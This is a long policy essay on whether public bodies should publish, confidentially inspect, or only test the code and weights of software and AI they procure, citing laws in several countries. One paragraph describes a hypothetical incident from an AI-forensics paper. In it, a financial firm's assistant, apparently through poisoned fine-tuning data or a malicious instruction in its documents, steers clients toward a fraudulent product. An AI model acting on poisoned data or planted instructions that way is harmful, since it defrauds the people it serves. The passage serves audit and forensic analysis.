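# Should governments require inspectable code and weights for the AI they buy?

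## What code and weights are, and what a government buyer can ask to see

Governments buy software to calculate benefits, allocate school places and choose which businesses to inspect, and they increasingly buy artificial intelligence (AI) models for office work such as drafting and summarising. Suppliers usually keep the inner workings to themselves. Some people think public bodies should buy only systems that someone outside the supplier can examine. Whether they are right depends partly on what there is to examine.

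Programmers write a conventional program as source code, a set of human-readable instructions. The U.S. SHARE IT Act of December 2024 (*118th Congress Public Law 187*) similarly defines source code as executable commands written in a programming language. The code contains the rule that the program applies. If the law sets an income limit, for example, some line of the code compares a claimant's income with that limit.

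To build a learned model, developers choose an architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. The adjusted numbers are the weights, also called parameters. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers reproduced in AGORA, similarly defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

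Configuration and outcome data also matter to anyone investigating a decision. Configuration covers the settings that an operator can change without touching the code or the weights. These include the threshold above which a case goes to an investigator, and the system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that the operator gives a language model ahead of each user's question. Outcome data are records of whom the system selected, refused or paid, and whether it was right.

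| Item | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Does the program apply the rule in the regulation? | Which settings are in force today? |
| Weights | In a small model, how much does each characteristic raise the score? | Is the score right about real people? |
| Training data | Whose past cases did the model learn from? | How does the finished model treat a given case? |
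| Configuration | Above what score does an official open a check? | Why did this person score so high? |
| Outcome data | How often was the system wrong, and about whom? | Which line, weight or setting caused the error? |

### Three worked cases

Suppose a regulation gives every household with an income of up to 400 a week a benefit of 120, and adds 25 per child for households with two or more children. A supplier delivers this:

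```
if income > 400:
    benefit = 0
else:
    benefit = 120
    if children > 2:
        benefit = benefit + 25 * children
```

The fifth line is wrong. The regulation covers households with two or more children, but the line covers only those with more than two, so a family with two children gets 120 a week instead of 170. Anyone who can read the regulation and a little code can find the mistake in a minute and say whom it affects. A tester without the code could find it only by trying a household with two children, because tests with none, one, three and four would all give the correct amount. Payment records would also show the error, but only after families had been underpaid.

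Reading the code would not catch every mistake of this sort. Programmers often keep a figure like the 400 limit in a separate settings file so that staff can update it each year. If the legislature raised the limit to 420 and nobody changed the file, payments would be wrong even though the code had no errors.

For the second case, suppose a benefits office buys a risk score, a number estimating how likely a case is to involve error or fraud, and uses it to choose whom to check. The supplier has fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted characteristics and converts the total into a probability. With lone parenthood as the only characteristic, the model has two weights, an intercept of -3 and a coefficient of 0.7:

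```
total = -3 + 0.7 * lone_parent      (1 for a lone parent, 0 otherwise)
probability = 1 / (1 + e^(-total))
```

The total is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that a case involves an error divided by the probability that it does not. For someone who is not a lone parent, the total is -3, which gives odds of about 1 to 20 and a probability of about 4.7%. For a lone parent, the total is -2.3, which gives odds of about 1 to 10 and a probability of about 9.1%. Adding 0.7 to the logarithm multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or roughly 2, so anyone who sees the 0.7 can tell that the model doubles the odds for lone parents. In a fuller model of the same form, the odds would still double whatever the claimant's other characteristics were, but the change in probability would vary. For example, a probability of 50% would rise to about 67%.

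Who gets a visit also depends on the threshold the office sets. If it checks everyone above 5%, it checks every lone parent and nobody else, while at 10% it checks no one. The weights also don't show whether lone parents really make more errors. The 0.7 may reflect a real difference, or past inspectors may have checked lone parents more often and so found more errors. The training data would help answer that question, and outcome data from a random sample of claimants would answer it more directly. If the system returns the probability, a tester can recover the 0.7 without seeing the weights, by submitting two invented claimants who differ only in lone parenthood and comparing their odds. If it returns only "check" or "do not check", the tester learns much less.

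Developers train a language model on a large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and the model produces an answer by repeating that prediction. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Reading one weight per second would take a person about 2,200 years and wouldn't show how the model reaches its answers. No weight has a label such as "lone parent", each answer results from billions of multiplications, and the effect of any one weight depends on the others. The source code doesn't help much either, since nearly the same code can run a model that is polite to applicants or one that accuses them all of fraud.

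Inspecting such a model means running computations on it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes which techniques need access to the model's internals. Auditors can use gradients, which measure how small changes would shift the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can study activations, the intermediate values the model calculates on the way to an answer. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to find out whether it has a harmful ability that it doesn't normally show. All of this takes specialists and suitable computers, so an ordinary reader can't inspect a language model the way they can inspect the benefit rule.

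The weights are also only part of what a department uses when it buys a chatbot. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has the weights and the training data, and can test whether someone poisoned the data used for fine-tuning. The firm has the logs, the system prompt and the documents the assistant searches, so it can trace a corrupted document or a malicious instruction, but it cannot look inside the model. A regulator who sees only the outputs must infer the cause, with less confidence than the other two. The paper does not measure how much confidence each party loses, but a public body that rents a model is in roughly the firm's position, and may be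 able to explain many failures from records it already holds.

### Levels of access

At a minimum, a buyer can ask for documents. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy for US agencies, told agencies what to request when they buy language models. The requested documents include an acceptable use policy and "cards" that describe the training process, the identified risks and the model's scores on standard tests, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. OMB also advised agencies to avoid requirements that would force a vendor to disclose weights, the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported. Purchasing staff can read the documents and repeat what is in them, subject to any confidentiality marking, but they cannot confirm it from the documents alone.

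Behavioural testing means judging a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside. Agency staff or anyone else with an account can do it, and they can usually publish the system's answers unless the supplier's terms forbid it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. But the evidence can become outdated, because providers sometimes update a model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an investigator then cannot reproduce the earlier result.

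Under supervised inspection, named reviewers sign a non-disclosure agreement, then read the code or run tests on the weights at the supplier's premises. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists safeguards that other industries already use for such visits, such as on-site document rooms, escorts and accounts that expire automatically. Casper and colleagues describe a remote version in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. Reviewers may report their conclusions afterwards, but the agreement they signed determines how much of the evidence they may show and whether the supplier can cut material from the report before it is published.

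An agency can instead hold its own copy. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments that license proprietary software for automated decisions to obtain and safeguard every released version. The government keeps the right to test those versions for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to bring in outside reviewers, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The reviewers can work without the supplier present and can go back to the version that produced a disputed decision. They may report what they find but may not release the code. A US agency that wants the same arrangement has to write it into the contract. JD Supra's *SHARE IT Act Requires Agencies to Share Custom-Developed Source Code* explains that even "unlimited rights" in software let an agency use it but do not oblige the supplier to deliver the code.

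Escrow fits awkwardly into this sequence because the agency's access changes over time. The supplier deposits the code or weights with a third party, who gives them to the agency only when an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Until then, nobody at the agency can inspect them. After the release, the agency can inspect them as if it had always held a copy, within the contract's limits.

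Once code and weights are published, anyone can examine them, including journalists, claimants' lawyers, rival firms and attackers. They can all say what they find, and the supplier cannot take the material back. Publication and confidential inspection both make a system inspectable, meaning that someone other than the supplier can examine it, but they differ in who can do so.

Researchers who write about audits mostly describe access as "black-box" or "white-box". They agree that black-box access means inputs and outputs only, but they define white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues use it to mean access to the weights and internal calculations, and put source code and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, white-box access includes the source code but typically not the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun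 include the training data as well. A supplier who promises "white-box access" in a contract could therefore be promising any of three things, so the agency would do better to list the items it wants by name.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Some developers have already published part of this material for anyone to use. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, defined two degrees of openness in a contract clause effective October 19, 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), describes a fully open model as a large language model whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all publicly available for inspection, including the code and datasets used for training, validation and testing. It describes an open-weight model as one whose weights are public but whose training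 code and data are not. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can run every test that needs the weights but cannot check what text the model learned from. With a fully open model, the researcher can also trace a behaviour back towards its training data, given enough computing power. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of the most capable closed-weight models, using secure access to non-public information because public information can mislead and may not reveal major risks.

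Even full openness covers only what the model's developer made. A department could run a benefits assistant on a fully open model without disclosing its system prompt, its thresholds or its record of whom it refused.

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what a government should require before it buys. Advocates of publication want public bodies to buy only systems whose source code and weights anyone can examine. Advocates of confidential inspection would let suppliers withhold both from the public, as long as named people who do not work for the supplier can examine them and report their findings. Others would have governments base the decision on documents and behavioural tests, check outcome data once a system is in use, and seldom ask for code or weights.

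## The case for publishing the code and weights that public bodies use

The best-known demand for publication comes from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes software anyone may use, study, share and change. In *Public Money?*, FSFE calls for a law requiring public bodies to release any software developed for them with public money under a free and open-source licence. It argues that "If it is public money, it should be public code as well." More than 200 organisations and 31,000 individuals have signed the campaign's open letter.

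This argument holds that the public should have access to what it paid for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, compares it with the case for open access to publicly funded research. On that reasoning, the duty to publish covers software that a government writes or commissions, but not a product that a company developed with its own money and licenses to many customers. Departments usually get language models by licensing such products.

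Other arguments are based on how the software affects people. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, argues in *Towards transparency of automated decisions* that without transparency nobody can audit public algorithms, find their errors or prevent arbitrary treatment. FSFE similarly argues in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* that public software affects people who never use it. For example, a claimant may never use the program that rejects their claim. If these effects are the reason for publishing, it doesn't matter who paid for the code, and a product the state buys should meet the same standard as one it writes.

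### Should people be able to read code like a statute?

Advocates of publication think a government acts unjustly when it applies its rules through secret programs, just as it would if it enforced secret statutes. Spain's Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in September 2025, when it ordered the government to give Civio the code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets an electricity subsidy. According to FSFE, the court reasoned that citizens need to be able to check such programs against the regulations they apply.

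That reasoning is narrower than the comparison with statutes. The regulation is the law and is already public, so a claimant can work out what the state owes them without seeing any code. They do need the code to check whether the office's program follows the regulation, which is more like checking an official's arithmetic than reading a statute.

The comparison fits a risk score better, because often no regulation sets how much each characteristic should count. France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, uses such a score to choose whom to check. Soizic Pénicaud, who co-founded the Observatoire des algorithmes publics (Odap), a volunteer group that keeps an inventory of French public algorithms, told a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026 that the score is a simple logistic regression (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2026). In a model like that, the weights and the list of characteristics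 they multiply may be the only exact statement of what makes a claimant look suspicious.

A statute is also complete in its text, whereas a program depends on data and settings, such as the income limit for a benefit, that publication often leaves out. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Open Source Software (OSS)* explains that making a program open source does not make public the data it uses and stores. British departments should publish code by default, but *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* advises them to leave out passwords, internal addresses and sensitive security thresholds. A department might well treat the score that triggers a fraud check as one of those thresholds. Statutes also carry dates, but a program can change from one week to the next, so readers have to trust that the published version is the one that made the decision.

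An advocate can reply that statutes are incomplete too. Legislatures leave many amounts and dates to regulations, and governments also publish the regulations. This is a good reply for settings that determine what a person is owed, so the income limit should be public along with the code. It is weaker for settings that determine whom an office checks. Tax authorities, for example, generally keep some of their criteria for choosing returns to audit confidential, even though the tax code is public.

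### Errors, reuse and dependence on one supplier

Officials who commission a program know what it should do, and may not look for cases where it does something else. Claimants' lawyers, journalists and campaigners have more reason to look. Pénicaud told the French National Assembly that access to source code, data and models would allow more of the technical audits that journalists and associations such as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net already carry out.

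Some general evidence suggests that open code has fewer mistakes. *The People's Code* (Rashbass and Robertson, 2019), a student study at the Harvard Kennedy School, compares open-source development to peer review and cites a scan of about a billion lines of code in which open-source programs had fewer defects on average than proprietary ones. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Em002-1 Practical Guidelines for Open Source Software in the Federal Administration* (2025) more cautiously says that quality can be higher, partly because programmers may take more care if they know that others will see their work. They might take more care even if nobody reads the code, but finding errors requires readers, and most government code has few.

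Rashbass and Robertson counted interactions with 5,672 projects that US federal agencies had put on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by January 2019. The median project had drawn six interactions in its lifetime and more than 1,100 had drawn none, while the top 20 accounted for 41% of the total. Only about a quarter of the interactions were comments, problem reports or proposed changes, and the rest were bookmarks and copies. Publication alone does not attract many reviewers, though some useful readers may have gone uncounted, since people can read a file on GitHub without leaving a trace, and one determined journalist may be enough.

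Governments have reused code that other public bodies published. California and New York used code from the federal site Data.gov for their own open-data sites, and several state and local governments adopted the code of a federal dashboard that shows traffic to government websites. The possible savings are harder to estimate. Rashbass and Robertson cite an estimate that almost a third of the $6 billion federal agencies spent on software each year was duplicative or wasteful. But they describe the $6 billion as the cost of proprietary licences and maintenance, so agencies could publish all their custom code and still waste much of that money.

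A buyer without the code also depends on the original developer for every change. Support alone can cost about 20% of the purchase price each year, according to Rashbass and Robertson. The Swiss Federal Chancellery points out that an agency with the code and the right to alter it can put maintenance or an extension out to tender without replacing the whole system. The Chancellery also warns that higher integration costs often cancel out the short-term savings on licences. However, a programme manager at the US Defense Information Systems Agency reported that replacing a vendor's product with an open-source one had saved $20 million a year. This example is from *Information Technology* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

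Agencies can reuse code and become independent of a supplier without publishing the code. They could share it only with one another, and an agency can leave its supplier if it holds a private copy and the right to have someone else change it. Publication also lets town councils, charities and foreign governments reuse the code, and lets a firm see what it would be maintaining before it bids.

### Which arguments apply to weights

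The comparison with statutes also holds for the weights of a small scoring model, but it mostly fails for a language model, because an ordinary reader can't interpret the weights. The argument about outside scrutiny still applies to language models, but only specialists can test them.

The argument about payment applies only to models that the state paid to develop. A department that fine-tunes a model to draft planning letters, for example, could pass the new weights to other departments at almost no cost, but it would first have to check what the model had memorised. Pénicaud told the Assemblée nationale that she, a journalist and a researcher had audited models from the French developer Mistral AI. They found that the company had trained on copyrighted works and that no safeguard stopped the models from reproducing them. A model fine-tuned on claimants' letters might also reproduce those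 letters.

The argument about dependence applies to weights even when a private company paid for the training. Pénicaud noted that a public body can use an open-weight model without buying a licence from a company, and called this an avenue worth exploring. A department with its own copy can move the model to a different hosting company and keep using it after the developer stops offering it. But the department still depends partly on the developer, because nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch without the training code and data.

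### France's Digital Republic Act

France's Digital Republic Act of October 2016 includes source code among the government documents that public bodies must release in certain circumstances, as FSFE explains. Courts have still blocked access in some cases. At the March 2026 hearing, Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, recalled one involving Parcoursup, the national system that allocates places in higher education. Cada, the commission on access to administrative documents, favoured release, but a court upheld the administration's refusal because of the risk from security flaws. Pénicaud told the same hearing that administrations face no penalty for ignoring the rules on algorithmic transparency.

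She also suggested that France explore making software suppliers hand over their source code, and said that publishing systems developed in-house could be a first step. She probably would not have proposed this if the Act already worked well for bought products.

Odap's inventory gives some idea of how little is public. For its 2025 edition, 70 volunteers listed 120 systems and found budget information for only 14. The Dutch government's inventory lists 1,384 systems. These counts don't measure compliance, because Odap does not aim to be exhaustive and a system can appear in an inventory while its code stays secret. Advocates of publication have more reason to worry about Pénicaud's remark that the most critical systems are often the least published, since those are the systems they most want to read.

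### Switzerland's EMBAG

The Swiss law is stricter, at least as written. Article 9 of the federal act on digital public services (EMBAG, or EMOTA in English), in force since 2024, requires federal authorities to publish the source code of software they develop or commission. Anyone may then use, improve and distribute the code free of charge. Authorities may withhold code only to protect third-party rights or for security reasons.

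The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre applies Article 9's duty to publish only to software that the administration creates, not to software brought in from outside. A tax office that licenses a commercial fraud detector therefore has nothing to publish under Article 9.

Weights are a harder case than source code. The Swiss Federal Chancellery defines source code as the human-readable text of a program, and says that publication usually also includes documentation, build instructions and automated tests. Suppose an authority commissions a risk score based on logistic regression. The authority has to publish the coefficients if the programmer writes them into the code, but the definition does not clearly cover them if they are kept in a separate file.

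Each authority is responsible for its own compliance and chooses its own platform, so finding a federal total would mean searching many sites. The nearest available figure is for the canton of Bern, which had its own earlier rules. According to *Open by default*, a blog post by the Swiss IT company ti&m, Bern had published only one application on its GitHub profile since 2018. The company argues that a single agency gains too little from publishing to make the effort unless it has to, so it expects the federal obligation to work better, but one canton's experience under different rules can't confirm this.

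### The US source code policy and the SHARE IT Act

In August 2016 OMB told federal agencies to share new custom-developed code with one another, and to publish at least 20% of it as open source in a three-year pilot. The policy did not cover commercial products, and agencies could withhold code for reasons such as national security, privacy or export law. OMB did not specify how to measure the 20%, so an agency could count lines of code, projects or money spent. Rashbass and Robertson point out that agencies had an incentive to release whatever was easiest.

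Congress made the pilot compulsory for the Department of Defense in 2017. GAO found that, as of July 2019, the department had published less than 10% of its custom code and had not agreed on how to measure its code. Its chief information officer objected that counting lines would undervalue small projects that needed a lot of research, while counting hours would undervalue good ideas that took little time. In December 2018, two months after the department sent out instructions, seven of the 11 officials GAO interviewed did not know about the legal mandate.

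The department rejected the 20% target, arguing that most of its custom software was for weapons systems. GAO replied that the department could choose other code to publish. That would work only if at least a fifth of the new code was safe to release, which neither side could know because the department had no full inventory. GAO later closed its recommendation on the target as "no longer valid" because the pilot had expired. Few civilian agencies write weapons software, so the 10% figure is weak evidence about the rest of the government.

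The pilot seems to have changed little across the government. Agencies added an average of 85 public projects a month in the two years before it began and 88 a month in the two years after. Interactions with the projects grew by 8% a month before the pilot and 4% a month after it began, though Rashbass and Robertson acknowledge that growth might have slowed even more without it. Sharing between agencies was also incomplete. When the House of Representatives passed the SHARE IT bill, 13 agencies still did not share the code they bought, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes Bill Pushing Agencies to Share Custom Code*.

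The *SHARE IT Act* of December 2024 requires agencies to share custom code with each other but sets no target for publishing it. Agencies must store the code where federal employees can access it, though the storage can be private, and their contracts must secure the rights to share and modify it across the government. The public is entitled only to metadata, which according to HHS, the US health department, includes a project's name, description, licence and web address. A claimant could learn from this that a program exists, but not how it works.

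The Act excludes commercial software and its configuration scripts. It also exempts classified code, code for national security systems and intelligence agencies, and any code that agencies may withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies can grant further exemptions where sharing would break export rules or put someone's privacy at risk. Older code is exempt until someone revises it.

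Whether the Act covers weights is debatable. Weights are numbers, and the Act defines source code as computer commands. But agencies must also share the "artifacts" required to build and deploy their custom code, and a program built around a learned model can't run without the model's weights. An agency's lawyers could argue either way about a model the agency had commissioned, but they would have a much weaker case for demanding the weights of a commercial one.

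Agencies had until July 21, 2025 to publish their metadata. On August 29, 2026, the Data.gov page *Federal Agency Source Code Repositories* listed 61 federal bodies, all marked "Not yet reported". This overstates the failure because the page records only what agencies have told Data.gov. The health department is on the list, yet GovCIO Media's *New SHARE IT Act Mandates Federal Code Sharing to Cut Software Costs* reported that it and two of its agencies had met the deadline. GAO's assessment of how agencies have carried out the Act is due by late December 2026.

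## The case for letting named inspectors look in confidence

The Swiss and US laws on publishing code don't cover commercial products, and most of the language models that departments get are commercial products. Starting from this gap, advocates of confidential inspection argue that the state and the auditors it chooses should be able to examine everything in a system that affects people's rights, but they don't think the public needs to see it. A contract can let an agency's reviewers examine a product that the supplier still owns, much as an auditor reads a company's accounts without publishing every invoice.

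Confidentiality also preserves trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it, and the law protects it only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the code ends that protection, but showing it to three reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement does not. The supplier of a language model has even more to lose, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for it. Confidentiality also helps security, because inspectors can learn what score triggers a fraud check without telling would-be fraudsters how to stay just below it.

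Advocates add that experts do most of the reading anyway. Most published US federal code has drawn little visible interest, and even fewer people could test a language model's weights. They conclude that the public loses little if the state pays competent people to do the inspecting. The argument is convincing for language models, but less so for a benefit rule, which a claimant's lawyer can read. A lawyer whose client has a grievance has reason to keep looking after a hired reviewer's contracted hours run out.

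A better argument, I would guess, for most agencies is that inspectors can see things that nobody could publish.

To find out whether a risk score treats lone parents fairly, a reviewer needs the training data and the outcome data, and both contain personal records. Those records could never be published in full, so a confidential review can examine more of the evidence than a public one, even though far fewer people take part.

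### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada has written this approach into its rules for federal departments. Under the April 2023 text of the Government of Canada directive, suppliers deliver every released version of licensed software to the department, but the government may access and test those versions only when necessary for a specific audit, investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. The government may bring in outside reviewers as part of this access, but claimants have no right to send their own.

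Canada's 2023 text combined a right to inspect code that the government licensed with a duty to release code that it owned. Departments had to release custom code unless it processed data in certain high security classes or an exemption in the Access to Information Act would have covered it. They could also decide who had access to the released code, so they did not have to publish it.

In 2024 Canadian officials proposed dropping the duty to release source code. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) explains that no other federal source code had to be released, because the government had already rescinded its earlier requirements. This is an argument from consistency, and the review cites no harm from releasing code. An advocate of publication could reply that software that helps decide people's cases deserves a stricter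 rule than other software.

The draft wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the rights of access, testing and outside review. It also extended the duty to keep every software version to include software the government writes itself. The updated directive came out in June 2025, according to Macdonald's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (2025), a slide presentation that does not list which proposals were adopted. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by a digital consultancy, gives June 24, 2026 as the deadline for systems that departments had built or bought before the update.

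The directive has large gaps. It covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or national security systems. It also excludes programs that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria, on the grounds that they do not replace anyone's judgment. The benefit program that underpaid families with two children would probably be excluded for that reason, even though it would be among the easiest to inspect.

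The directive does cover a language model that summarises a client's file for the officer who decides the case. If the department rents that model over the internet, it never receives the weights. The access clauses refer to "software components" but do not mention weights, so the department could argue that it has no duty to obtain them. It could also ask a federal review board for an exception.

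### Peer review before launch

Canadian departments also need outside experts for a more routine task, peer review. Each department scores its own systems on a four-level impact scale, and any system at level II or above must be reviewed. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) added a requirement that the department publish the review, or a summary of it, before launch.

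The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide sur l'examen par les pairs des systèmes décisionnels automatisés* (2025) suggests giving reviewers the source code, access to the model and, if the review requires it, data with identifying details removed. Reviewers need relevant expertise, normally at least five years' experience and a suitable security clearance, and they must keep what they learn confidential. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

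However, the reviewers' main task is to check the department's impact assessment and its supporting documents. They do not have to reproduce any results, so a reviewer could receive the code and never run it. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, describes an independent audit as mandatory at level IV, but the 2023 text and the 2024 draft require only peer review by at least two experts.

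The immigration department, for example, published the impact assessment for its system for sorting visa applications, together with a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. These documents show the public that the system was peer reviewed, but not whether any department has used its right to open a supplier's product. The 2024 draft would make departments publish the results of reviews and audits but not of investigations or court cases, so some uses of the access right could leave no public record.

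### When EU regulators can demand code

Unlike Canada's directive, which gives rights to the buyer, the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives powers to regulators. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including judging eligibility for public benefits and deciding school admissions. National market surveillance authorities, which check products against EU rules, can demand a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data when their task requires it.

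Authorities can get the source code only as a last resort. An authority must give reasons for its request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it can carry out with the supplier's data and documents, or have found them insufficient. It must then keep the code confidential.

This order spares suppliers unnecessary requests, but an authority may not know that its tests were insufficient. The faulty benefit program would pass any set of tests that left out families with two children, and the tester would have little reason to ask for the code. The Act probably does not cover that program, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only executes rules written by people. But tests of a learned model can also miss cases that matter.

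The Act's provision on source code does not mention weights, but another provision does. It lets the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems examine a trained model and its relevant parameters once other reasonable means have failed. A supplier could argue that lawmakers would have named the weights in both places if they had wanted market surveillance authorities to have them.

The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. To do this, it can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts. A town council that buys a chatbot built on the same model does not have these powers.

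The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed later dates, which the *EU Digital Package Handbook* (2025) gives as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those covered by Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. On that timetable, an authority could not demand a benefits system's code before December 2027, because there would be no high-risk requirements to check it against.

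### The EU model clauses

A public body can write access into its own contract instead of depending on a regulator. The EU model clauses are standard terms for this purpose, developed with the Commission's backing and based on the City of Amsterdam's experience. An early draft required the supplier to help the public body explain decisions made with the system, and an optional line extended this duty to the source code and technical specifications, as Sanchez-Graells, in *Public procurement and [AI] source code transparency, a (downstream) competition issue*, points out.

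An optional clause is easy to lose in a negotiation. An official who wants the code has to ask for it, and the supplier can ask for a higher price in return. In Canada, by contrast, the official has to seek an exception to go without it. Sanchez-Graells expected contracts to follow the general rules, and thought it unlikely that those rules would require source code transparency. If that is right, few European buyers will choose the option.

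### Can the public trust the inspector?

Critics who favour publication object that a claimant who distrusts the department must now trust experts the department picked. Canadian departments choose their reviewers, may pay them, and help write the summary if they don't publish the full report. Button also points out that nobody independently verifies the impact levels or enforces the directive. To limit this problem, the peer review guide advises departments to avoid using their own staff as reviewers and to avoid swapping reviews with other departments.

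The visa system offers some evidence that published reviews do not satisfy the people affected. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the official documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants were still comparing cases to work out how decisions were made. But people who post about visas on Reddit may be more confused or worried than other applicants, and the study did not test whether publishing the code would have helped. Many applicants presumably want to know why an officer refused them, which neither the code nor a general review can explain.

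One reply is to give people the reasons for decisions made about them. Under the 2024 Canadian draft, anyone refused a benefit or service with the help of a system at level II or above would be told the main factors behind the system's output, such as the scoring or the weights of certain factors. For a simple risk score, that could give claimants most of what they need without releasing any code.

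Governments can also choose inspectors who do not answer to the department, such as a parliamentary auditor or a court-appointed expert. A court could also admit the claimant's own expert under the same confidentiality terms. Inspectors can publish findings that others can check. A reviewer who found the error in the benefit program could report which families it underpays, and anyone with access to the program could confirm it. Judgments are harder to check. If a reviewer concludes that a model's training data were good enough, outsiders who disagree cannot examine the evidence.

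### Can the supplier trust the state?

Suppliers, on the other hand, worry that the code they hand over will leak. Officials leave for jobs with competitors, and government computers get hacked. Canada's delivery rule adds to the risk, since every released version of a product licensed by 20 departments could end up in 20 places. If a copy leaks, the supplier can sue, but it cannot make the code secret again.

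Advocates of inspection can reply that companies already trust governments with valuable secrets. Drug makers, for example, give regulators confidential details of how they make their medicines. The comparison is weaker for weights, because a rival needs a factory to use a stolen manufacturing process but only suitable computers to run a stolen model.

Reviewers can inspect a model at the supplier's premises, or through the kind of remote access that Casper and colleagues describe, without the supplier handing over a copy. But the state then depends on the supplier to keep old versions and show reviewers the right one. A contract could require the supplier to preserve each version and give the department a digital fingerprint of it, a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers could then confirm that they are inspecting the model that handled a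 disputed case, while the weights stay with the supplier.

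## The case for buying on documents and tests

Inspecting code or weights takes experts, time and the supplier's cooperation, and supporters of a third approach doubt that agencies get enough in return. They propose that agencies rely on the supplier's documents, tests the agencies run themselves and, once the system is in use, outcome data.

Tests have one clear advantage over reading code, because they examine the system as the office runs it. If the income limit rises to 420 and nobody updates the benefit program's settings file, a reviewer of the code finds nothing wrong. But a tester who enters a household with an income of 410 gets a payment of 0, when the regulation gives at least 120. A test of a chatbot covers together the weights, the system prompt and the documents it searches.

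### Is source code necessary or sufficient?

The best-known scholarly version of the argument is *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and six co-authors. They argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair.

Code alone is often not enough because results can also depend on data, settings and random numbers, and because readers can't tell whether the office ran the version they were shown.

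The paper argued that seeing the code is often unnecessary because cryptography can prove some facts about a secret program. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint of the program. Nobody can work out the program from it, but the agency can't later switch to a different program without being caught. With each decision, the agency issues a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that the committed program produced this result from this person's data. The proof reveals nothing else about the program, and a claimant's lawyer can check it without seeing any code.

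Such a proof shows that the agency fixed its rules in advance and applied the same ones to everybody. The faulty benefit program would pass, since it underpays every family with two children by the same rule. An agency could also try to prove that the program meets a stated requirement, such as paying those families 170, but only if someone thought to state it. Producing a proof also takes far more computing than running the program, which matters little for a benefit rule but a great deal for a language model with billions of weights.

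The article is weaker support for buying on tests than it may seem. Kroll and his co-authors also doubted that outsiders could learn enough by testing a finished system, and they wanted agencies to design systems so that others could verify them. If code is insufficient, an agency needs something besides the code, but it may still need the code too.

### The suppliers' version

Software companies' arguments are mostly about property, price and speed. Two trade groups made these arguments in comments on GSA's 2026 draft contract clause for language models. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, objected to the government owning custom work built on a company's existing products. It warned that companies might build separate government versions to keep their rights clear and update those versions less often, which could leave agencies that ask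 for too much with older products.

Smaller developers worry more about uncertainty. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) argues that a company will raise its price if it can't predict how an agency will judge its model, because it has to allow for the cost of losing the contract, and that small firms would suffer most because many lack the lawyers to interpret vague terms.

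These predictions are plausible, but both groups have an interest in lighter terms, and neither estimated the extra cost. Their comments are also poor evidence of what requiring source code or weights would cost, because GSA's first draft was milder and did not require either for commercial models.

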